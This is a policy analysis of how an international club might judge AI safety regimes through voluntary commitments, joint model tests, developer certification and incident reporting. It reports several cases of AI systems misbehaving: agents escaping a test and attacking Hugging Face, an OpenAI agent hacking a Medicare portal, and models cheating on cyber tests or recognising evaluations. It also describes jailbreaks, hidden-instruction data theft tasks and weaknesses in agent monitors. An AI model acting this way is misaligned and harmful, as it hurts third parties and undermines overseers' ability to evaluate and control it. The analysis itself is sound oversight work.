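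The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the text published by the Dutch government, commits developers to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment would cover tests like the one OpenAI's agents escaped from in July, over which the EU's legal powers are doubtful.

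The promise on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows no outside evaluation today could argue that it is keeping this promise. Signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this requires nothing of a developer in a country whose authorities have not set or recognised any.

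The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies that signed on the first day, and it remained open to others. A day later, the Dutch list had nine governments, including the new signatories Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, because it did not include Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). In September, France and the United Kingdom had not joined a declaration in which more than 20 countries called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models.

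### Who signed and who did not

The table shows which large American developers made each set of promises.

| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Accord 2026 | Paris Call 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Joined later | Yes | No |
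| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all four. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft attended the lunch where other companies agreed to the accord, but that neither company signed it.

The Paris column shows that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed although the US government did not. Their signatures should not count as evidence of a US regime, just as a USB-C port on an iPhone is not evidence that the country where it is sold has a charger law.

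The US government has its own voluntary programme. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, developers can give the government access to unreleased models for up to 30 days before they release them to trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* explains that the order rules out mandatory licensing. Officials agreed the detailed framework with companies in August but kept it private, which annoyed smaller developers (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). In a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked the president to release the framework. A club would need to read it to judge whether it is comparable.

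### How well companies kept the 2023 promises

The most detailed evidence on whether companies keep their commitments comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence of each in the 16 signatories' own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

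The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 25 of the 30, followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Apple met four, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did well where keeping the promise was cheap or good for business. All 16 reported what their models could do, which is also advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and only those two showed that they had tested for every risk on the list. On protecting model weights, 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none met more than two of the three indicators.)

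This resembles the mock compliance that Walter found in Asian banking. But a zero in this study means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had mostly not promised to publish any, and they have good reasons to keep quiet about security. An outsider who reads only public documents can't tell whether a company has no programme or is keeping one secret.

Other scores are too generous. The commitment to label AI-generated audio and images has the highest average score, 92 per cent, partly because half the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct undermined them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

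The study can't show whether the promises changed companies' behaviour. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74 per cent and the other ten companies 41 per cent. The forum may have helped its members comply, or careful companies may have been more likely to join. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies to sign were already doing more of what they promised. If so, signing was a sign that a company was already careful and did little to change its behaviour.

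The main Seoul promise is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. Twenty companies had signed by 2025, and METR counted twelve with a published framework that year. So eight had apparently missed a deadline they had publicly accepted and could have met with little effort. More recent counts would be weaker evidence of whether companies keep voluntary promises, because SB 53 has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026.

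### Promises that companies later weakened

A company can also keep its promises by changing them. These are four well-known cases.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google | Removed a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
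| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves its security standard had to stop, days before releasing the first model that had to meet the standard |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped a 2023 pledge to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models |

All three companies published the changes, and companies can have good reasons for making them. Anthropic wrote its original pledge when nobody knew what adequate safeguards for later models would look like. OpenAI's clause requires the company to acknowledge the change publicly and to judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

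Still, OpenAI's clause is a serious problem for a club. Suppose five developers in five countries adopt it, and one releases a dangerous model without safeguards. The other four may then relax their own safeguards without breaking their commitments. A club exists to prevent this kind of race, so it gains little from a commitment that lapses when a race begins.

### The case for counting promises

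Companies can make promises much faster than legislatures can pass laws. According to Stan's October report, the accord grew out of a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg and the Speaker of the House at a state dinner the week before the signing. A new model can make a rule obsolete within months, so a club that counted only statutes would always be judging countries on old evidence.

Company commitments can also be more detailed than law. Under SB 53, an adjudicator has to read a Californian developer's own framework to learn what tests it runs and what results would stop a release. Company practice also often precedes law, as it did with most of the state bills that CSIS compared. A club that gave no credit for outside testing until a legislature required it would have ignored years of real testing.

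Voluntary standards sometimes become law. *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* argues that regulators and courts often use them as reference points, though its publisher, BBB National Programs, runs self-regulation schemes and so has an interest in saying this. The accord ends by suggesting that it may make sense to turn its steps into laws or regulations over time.

### The case against

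The strongest objection to counting voluntary commitments is that they don't cover companies that never signed. A developer that moves to a country for its weak rules is the least likely to volunteer for stricter ones, so promises from six companies already there are almost no evidence of how a seventh that arrives next year will behave. A law with a computing threshold would cover the new company from the day its model crossed the threshold.

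A signatory that breaks the accord faces only bad publicity. The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked AFP, "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?", though he added that companies can't simply ignore such codes while calls for regulation grow louder. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. CeSIA, a French safety group, has made a similar complaint about the Paris Call.

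The companies also largely write the standards they are judged against. Zuckerberg circulated the first draft of the accord, and Elon Musk, who signed it, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, sees this as part of a wider trend of providers setting the standards for their own systems.

If a club gave credit for voluntary commitments, governments could gain access with little effort. A president could collect company signatures and present them to the club the same week. He would also have less reason to pass a law, which would take political effort and annoy the companies without improving the country's access. The Federation of American Scientists sees soft law as a useful first step but fears a decade of voluntary commitments without enforceable accountability.

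### Putting law behind a promise

Some arrangements are partly voluntary and partly binding. The useful test is to ask what would still bind the company if it broke its promise, withdrew it or never made it.

| Arrangement | Company breaks the promise | Company withdraws it | Company never made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accord or Paris Call | Bad publicity | Nothing is left | Not covered |
| EU code, under the AI Act | The Commission can enforce the underlying duty | The duty remains | Same duty |
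| Framework under SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | It must publish a new framework and its reasons | Every large developer must publish one |
| Deception law | An order, and possibly a later penalty | Earlier false statements can still be deceptive | Not covered |

The EU code passes this test best. Meta refused to sign it in 2025 but still has to assess and reduce the severe risks of any model the AI Act covers. A club can therefore count this legal duty for every provider and treat the code as evidence of what the Commission expects. The club should credit the code's extra promises only to companies that signed.

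SB 53 legally requires a company to follow the safety framework it writes, so the legislature doesn't have to write technical rules. But the company can lower the standard by rewriting the framework, as long as it explains why. It can also promise less in that framework than in its voluntary policies. Anthropic, for instance, publishes its SB 53 compliance framework separately from its more ambitious voluntary policy. The club should count California's requirement to have a framework and follow it, then read what each framework requires.

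Deception law is the least reliable of these. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about something that matters to them, and a broken safety promise might qualify. Facebook is the best precedent. In 2012 it settled charges that it had broken privacy promises to its users, accepting an order but paying no fine. It faced a financial penalty only in 2019, when it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

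A legal case over an AI safety pledge would be harder to win. A Facebook user can read a privacy promise and rely on it, but few consumers choose a chatbot because of a pledge its maker gave the White House. A promise to allow outside testing "where appropriate" is also very hard to prove false. If companies expected prosecution for broken promises, their lawyers would advise them to make vaguer ones.

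### When a promise works like a rule

A voluntary commitment can work like a rule only if it is specific enough to be broken. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments name a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* also recommends target dates. "We will support independent evaluation where appropriate" includes none of these. By contrast, an adjudicator could check model by model whether a company had kept a promise to "give the national AI institute 30 days with every model trained on more than 10^26 operations, and publish its summary before release."

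Someone other than the company must check whether it keeps its promise and be free to report a failure. The accord's auditors could fill this role, but the accord has no rules for them. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) criticises this omission. The promise must also cover every developer in the country that could cause the harm. A government can arrange this without writing the technical content, for example by making an adequate set of commitments a condition of training any model above a threshold.

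Breaking the promise must cost the developer more than keeping it. Suppose a promised safety test would delay a release by two months and cost the developer $300 million in lost sales. If outsiders would detect a skipped test half the time, the penalty has to exceed $600 million to make skipping it unprofitable. SB 53's maximum penalty is far below that, though a lawsuit or angry customers could add a great deal to the developer's losses. The EU's maximum of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would exceed $600 million only for a company with more than $20 billion in annual turnover.

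Finally, the company must not be able to withdraw its commitment faster than the club can respond. If the club needs six months to review a country's access, a company that can drop its safeguards overnight could train and release a model before the review ends. A law could require companies to give six months' notice before weakening a commitment and keep the old commitment in force during that period.

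The White House Accord meets part of the first condition, because its promises now have dates, but it meets none of the others. Congress could meet most of them with a short statute requiring every frontier developer to publish specific commitments, submit to outside checks, give notice before weakening the commitments and pay a penalty proportional to its revenue for breaking them. The companies could still write the technical details. The club would then have a law to count, but it would still have to judge whether the commitments were any good.

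## Model evaluation results as evidence of a regime

A club could check whether a country's laws and companies' promises work by testing the models developed under them. Testers can give the same evaluation to models from every applicant country.

The case for relying on tests and ignoring laws is fairly strong. The club's members want to prevent AI-assisted pathogens and cyberattacks, and good laws in the country where a model was made don't help a hospital that is attacked with it. Similarly, the EU's carbon border charge is based only on a plant's emissions, regardless of foreign efficiency standards. Tests also need less cooperation than inspections. A foreign regulator can refuse to open its case files, but anyone can download an open-weight model, and a government that doubts a result can repeat the test itself.

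The club would have to arrange many of the tests itself. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm found published safety results for only 31 of them, and for only nine by launch. The companies may have run other tests without publishing the results.

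### Joint tests by government institutes

Government AI institutes have already tried testing the same models together. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the ten members of their network as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member.

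In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The table gives their scores in per cent, taken from *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
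| School maths, after joint debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The gap in maths arose because the institutes' software read answers differently and set different limits on their length. The gap almost disappeared once the three teams had compared code and transcripts. The gap in reading arose because the American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time perfecting its instructions, while the other two gave basic instructions. No team had made a mistake, but if these had been scores for a dangerous skill and the club's limit had been 80, the American institute would have reported a dangerous model and the British institute an acceptable one.

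A second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well two models' safeguards worked in ten languages. Human reviewers found errors in the automatic grading, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against treating the results as a sign that any system is safe to release.

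The third exercise tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine participants, not including the United States, gave two unnamed models simulated tools and 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of private information. They ran the tasks in English and eight other languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. In others, an innocent request led the agent to a file with hidden instructions to steal data. Averaged across languages, the larger model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks and the smaller one about 23 per cent.

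These pass rates are a poor measure of safety because they also depend on how capable the agent is. An agent could fail a harmless task because it couldn't use the tools. The Canadian team found that low capability could also make an agent look safer. When the models went along with a harmful request, they often completed it in English but only partly completed it in Farsi. On tasks about private information, the smaller model scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English, probably because it was worse at following the hidden instructions. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

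Human reviewers also disagreed with each other about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's identity. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two language models used as judges disagreed with the humans in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases and were usually more lenient.

With 156 tasks and a single run, chance could move a score near 50 per cent by about 8 points in either direction. The larger model scored 57 per cent in English and 47 per cent in Farsi. With a pass mark of 50 per cent, it would have passed in English and failed in Farsi, even though the difference could be due to chance.

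The British, Australian and EU teams also tested two open models on hacking exercises. One set of instructions referred to encrypt.txt when the file was really encrypt.py, and that error caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. Such faults can make a model look worse at hacking than it is, and a club could mistake that poor performance for safety.

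In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first joint guide to testing, *Best Practice* (2026). The guide covers automatically graded tests, mostly of what models can do. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents and studies of how much a model helps a human, all of which a club would need. The network's members plan to work on agents next.

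### American tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, has published the best-known government tests of another country's models. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

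CAISI has since tested other Chinese models. In November 2025 it found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, though behind the leading American ones. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. That evaluation reports capability and cost but no tests of safeguards, so a club could not use it to judge how well the model refuses dangerous requests.

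A Chinese official could object that a rival government chose the tests. CAISI's instructions are to assess "adversary AI systems", and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the first DeepSeek results showed that "American AI dominates". In February 2026 CAISI (2026) said it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network. One of its 2025 benchmarks counted how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. A club should leave out that benchmark because it tests political content, just as it should leave out China's own tests of political content.

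The objection is weaker against the jailbreak result, because outsiders can download the DeepSeek models and try similar attacks themselves. Small differences in method are also unlikely to explain a gap between 94 and 8 per cent, since the widest gap between institutes in the 2024 exercise was under 10 points. The objection is stronger against the private benchmarks, because outsiders cannot inspect the questions.

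CAISI chose its benchmarks for the V4 evaluation before seeing any results, which guarded against one kind of bias, but the choice still affected how capable V4 looked. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, while on CAISI's it resembled one released eight months earlier. The table compares V4 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's benchmarks.

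| Benchmark | Are the questions public? | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Shown to a few outsiders at most | 63% | 46% |

V4 is 1 and 5 points behind on the public tests and 16 and 17 points behind on the private ones. One would expect this if DeepSeek had trained its model on the public questions, but it isn't proof, because the private tests may measure skills at which V4 is weaker.

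A club would also have to treat high scores on some of these tests as a sign of risk, whereas CAISI treats low capability as a shortcoming, as a customer would. V4 solved an estimated 32 per cent of a set of difficult hacking challenges and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent, so on this measure GPT-5.5 would be more dangerous in a criminal's hands.

China is building its own safety benchmark, as Chen reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026). If each government relies only on its own tests, each may find that its own developers do best. A club could reduce this problem by letting both sides propose tests, fixing the list in advance and having both sides run every test.

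### The same model in two countries

Even a perfectly fair test of a model can't show the club whether a country's rules made the model safe. Suppose a developer sells the same chatbot in two countries. The first requires an outside safety test before release, and the second has no AI law. The club's testers send the chatbot 1,000 dangerous requests in each country, and it refuses 960 both times. The second country could accurately report that score in its application. But the refusals may be due to the first country's law or the developer's own caution, and nothing in the second country would stop a careless developer from moving there and selling a chatbot that refuses nothing.

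A club could go badly wrong if it judged a country's laws by its models' scores, as the DeepSeek results show. When CAISI published them, China already required public chatbots to pass refusal tests before launch. The United States had no federal or state frontier safety law in force, since California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026. A club that ranked regimes by jailbreak scores would have concluded that having no frontier safety law works better than having China's rules. The American models more likely scored better because their developers had put more work into resisting jailbreaks, for commercial reasons or because of rules elsewhere, such as the EU's.

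If a developer sold a version of its model with fewer safeguards in another country, the difference between the two versions would suggest that the first country's rules had some effect. A club could also compare changes over time. Suppose the average refusal rate rises from 60 to 80 per cent in a country that passes a safety law, and from 60 to 75 per cent in a similar country that doesn't. The law may then account for about 5 of the 20 points. But this method needs several developers in each country, and most countries have no frontier developer at all. It also works badly when the same developers sell in both countries, because they may improve one model for both markets.

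### What a model test misses

A test of a released model can't show what its developer does with unreleased ones. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were taking part in a test, not serving customers. A test also can't show how well the developer protects the model's weights, because the model gives the same answers whether the weights are kept in a guarded data centre or on a server that is easy to break into. Nor does it show how quickly the developer reports an accident or whether the regulator responds.

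Results also go out of date quickly. CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025 and was testing V4 seven months later. A club that had granted access based on the first evaluation would have known very little about the model developers were using by then. For open-weight models, testing after release is also too late to keep a dangerous model off the internet. Moonshot published Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI evaluated it later that month.

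Governments can't always run the tests they want. The UK AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents in one of them acted against real people. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. A club that relied on one institute for evaluations would need a plan for such gaps.

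### How results can mislead

A developer could submit a version of its model with stronger safeguards than the one it sells. For an open-weight model, testers can avoid this by downloading the public file. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, they can buy access as ordinary customers and compare its answers with the submitted version's. Some differences would have innocent causes. The network's guide warns that companies can serve the same model with different capabilities, for example by compressing it to save money, so testers should record which service they used.

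Training on known questions is harder to detect. Developers want low scores on tests of dangerous skills, unlike on commercial benchmarks, so a developer could train its model to fail known questions about pathogens while leaving the underlying skill mostly intact. Keeping the questions private makes this more difficult, but it also prevents the country under review from checking the test, and being able to check it was one of the main attractions of testing. An institute that both sides trust could hold the questions and let each side's experts read them under supervision.

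Test results can also understate what a model can do if the testers make little effort. Testers have to experiment with instructions, tools and computing time to find out what it can do, as the differences in the 2024 reading scores show. A government testing its own leading developer has little reason to try hard. It could give the model one basic instruction and truthfully report that the model failed the dangerous task. The club should ask what the testers tried and how much the score was still rising when they stopped.

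The result also depends on whether the safeguards were on. A model might answer 2 per cent of dangerous questions with its safeguards on and 90 per cent with them off. The first figure is the relevant one when customers can use the model only through well-protected servers. The second matters more for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards, and for any model whose weights could be stolen. A government could report whichever figure suited it, so a club should ask for both.

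A model's own behaviour can distort its evaluation results. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in one British study cheated on cyber tasks, which can make them look more capable than they are. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute's December report, found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, and a model's results are weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use if it can recognise a test. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, though this could be true of models from any country.

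### Disproving claims and checking regulators

Despite these problems, a test can disprove a safety claim much more easily than prove one. If a government claims that its developers' models reliably refuse malicious requests, a result like DeepSeek's 94 per cent is enough to refute that claim.

A good result is much weaker evidence than a bad one. Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get help with a pathogen, and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be 1 per cent, because a model with that rate would withstand all 300 attempts about 5 per cent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). A criminal who made 1,000 similar attempts could then expect about ten successes, or more if they were more inventive than the testers. A club could therefore suspend access after a serious failure until the country explained it, but it shouldn't treat a pass as grounds for granting access.

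Tests are probably most useful to a club for checking a foreign regulator's own testing. The club would choose a few models that the regulator had tested and ask for the questions, settings, model versions and full transcripts. Its testers would first repeat the regulator's tests exactly, then add their own questions and try harder to draw out dangerous skills. CAISI did something similar on a small scale with V4 when it reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to make sure its own set-up was working.

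If the results don't match, the two sides should compare transcripts before either alleges bad faith. Singapore's first maths score was more than 6 points below the American one for a technical reason. If a large gap remains after the comparison, the regulator might have tested carelessly, or the developer might have given it a different model from the one on sale. The regulator could reasonably refuse to send weapons-related test questions abroad. Canada's institute, whose proposal UK AISI summarises, favours openness about methods but would withhold sensitive material like this. In that case, the club's testers could repeat those tests on the regulator's premises.

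This use of testing avoids much of the attribution problem, because the club judges the regulator's own work. A country with no testing programme couldn't pass by pointing to a safe model from abroad. But a regulator may test competently and still let a dangerous model through, so the club should also find out which models failed and what the regulator did next.

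## Certifying a developer or certifying its country

A club that checks a foreign regulator's work learns about the country, but not necessarily about each developer based there. A developer may be careful even if its country has no AI regulator, or careless even if its country has a good one. The club could instead certify developers individually, and outside evaluators have begun to collect the kind of evidence it would need.

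### An organisation that certifies countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, make the most detailed case for certifying countries. They want states to create an International AI Organization that certifies jurisdictions, not firms or AI projects. It would work roughly like this:

1. States agree on minimum standards for frontier AI.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator applies them to local developers.
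3. The organisation audits the state's oversight and certifies the state if it meets the standards.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to sell those states advanced chips.

Each member of a group is normally tempted to leave it to the others to punish a rule-breaker. Trager and colleagues suggest that, after some lead time, certification should require a state to impose the trade bans. A state that kept trading with an uncertified country would then risk its own certificate, so members could avoid enforcing the rules only by cooperating with one another.

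The proposal borrows from three existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states oversee aviation, and the United States and others can bar airlines from countries whose oversight is inadequate. The International Maritime Organization audits states in a similar way, and ports can detain or turn away ships from states that fail. The Financial Action Task Force also judges whether authorities apply their country's rules in practice.

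Secrecy is a major reason for certifying countries. If international inspectors visited developers directly, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites, a state with a leading AI company might fear that the inspectors would pass the company's secrets to rivals. When the country is certified instead, only its own regulator deals with the company, and that regulator can also react faster to a breach. A poorer state without the necessary experts could ask the international organisation to monitor its firms as a service. National law also binds future developers, not just a single certified company.

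The import ban would be very hard to enforce today. A foreign carmaker may well use a Chinese open-weight model to write its software, and if China had no certificate, certified states would have to keep the car out. Customs officers would need to know which models every supplier had used. The Forest Stewardship Council handles a similar problem by tracing wood through every company that handles it. Trager and colleagues point to ways of marking digital files, but a finished program doesn't necessarily carry any trace of the model that helped write it.

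The proposal also leaves out AI that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence. Trager and colleagues expect agreement on military limits to take longer. In the meantime, a government could protect a developer's riskiest project from review by taking it over.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement avoids the customs problem by tying certification to chip access instead of trade in finished goods. Within each country, only developers that accept oversight could assemble enough chips to train a frontier model. He also wants the international agency to try out data centre inspections, which again raises the concern that secrets could leak.

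Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit, but the organisation still does not exist three years and several AI summits later.

### The case for certifying developers

Suppose a company in a country with no frontier AI law tests its models thoroughly, guards their weights and gives outside experts access. A club that certifies only countries would exclude the company because its government had not acted. The company could only lobby its government or move.

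The EU's carbon border charge avoids this problem by letting a clean steel plant report its own verified emissions, even if other plants in its country are dirty. An AI club could similarly certify individual developers, because according to Belfield, governing frontier AI means watching only five to ten very large companies.

However, a verifier can measure how much a plant emitted last year, while a club cares mostly about what a developer will do with its next model. A developer could also do its careful work in a certified subsidiary and run risky experiments in an uncertified one, like the steel company that sends its clean steel to Europe and sells the dirty steel elsewhere. A certificate would therefore have to cover the whole corporate group.

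### What METR could check at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough recent example of outside access. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on new models, which matters to a club because faster progress leaves regulators less time to react.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave METR more access than it had expected. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access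 to the models themselves.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work.

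The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers speed up. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

The redactions would matter less to a club than to the public, because a club's assessors could read the full evidence, as METR did, and publish only their conclusions. But member governments would then have to trust the assessors' judgement, and they might not trust assessors from a rival country.

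METR's access was most useful for comparing Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from data in the private version that the speed-up was 1.97 on one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

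Anthropic's public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thinks those models may have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An adjudicator with only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

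METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's reasoning in the February risk report, finding that a staff survey provided little evidence about the risk and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but because of evidence from elsewhere. A club would want an assessor to judge a company's argument separately from its conclusion, because a company that reaches the right conclusion with a weak argument may be wrong about its next model.

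### Grading companies from outside

Scorecards cover more companies but involve much less access. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven experts graded nine companies for the summer 2026 edition. Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the six domains. *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (AFP, 2026) adds that the industry did badly on "existential" threats.

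Even the best companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, received only a C+ in the December 2025 edition, while Alibaba Cloud received a D−. The experts based those grades on public documents and a voluntary questionnaire. Such a scorecard therefore has much the same weakness as a governance index of countries, because a company that publishes more gives graders more to reward. Graders who worked from Anthropic's public August report could not have known about the 1.97 figure.

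An overall grade also covers subjects that may fall outside a club's scope. The 2026 panel criticised Anthropic's military work, which a club limited to civilian AI would leave out. Grades in individual domains would be more useful to a club, mainly for deciding which developers to examine first.

### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

A club would also want to know how quickly a developer reports its own accidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website with statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The timeline of the breach mostly follows Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

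| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An agent researching medical spending hacks the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
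| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. The prime minister still complained that the company took "way too long" to report the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). OpenAI accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). The last date in the table also comes from the Bot Mutiny article.

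OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice the breach and at least four more to report it. New York's 72-hour deadline would shorten only the second delay. If the 72 hours had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days before it did. But the report would have gone to New York's authorities, not to Australia. A club would also have to require the developer or its home regulator to notify the affected country.

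An assessor who visited OpenAI in July would have found no record of the Medicare breach, because the company did not yet know about it. A clean record is therefore reliable only if the developer's monitoring is. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. A club would learn more from such a test than from a count of past incidents.

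### Weak points in a developer's certificate

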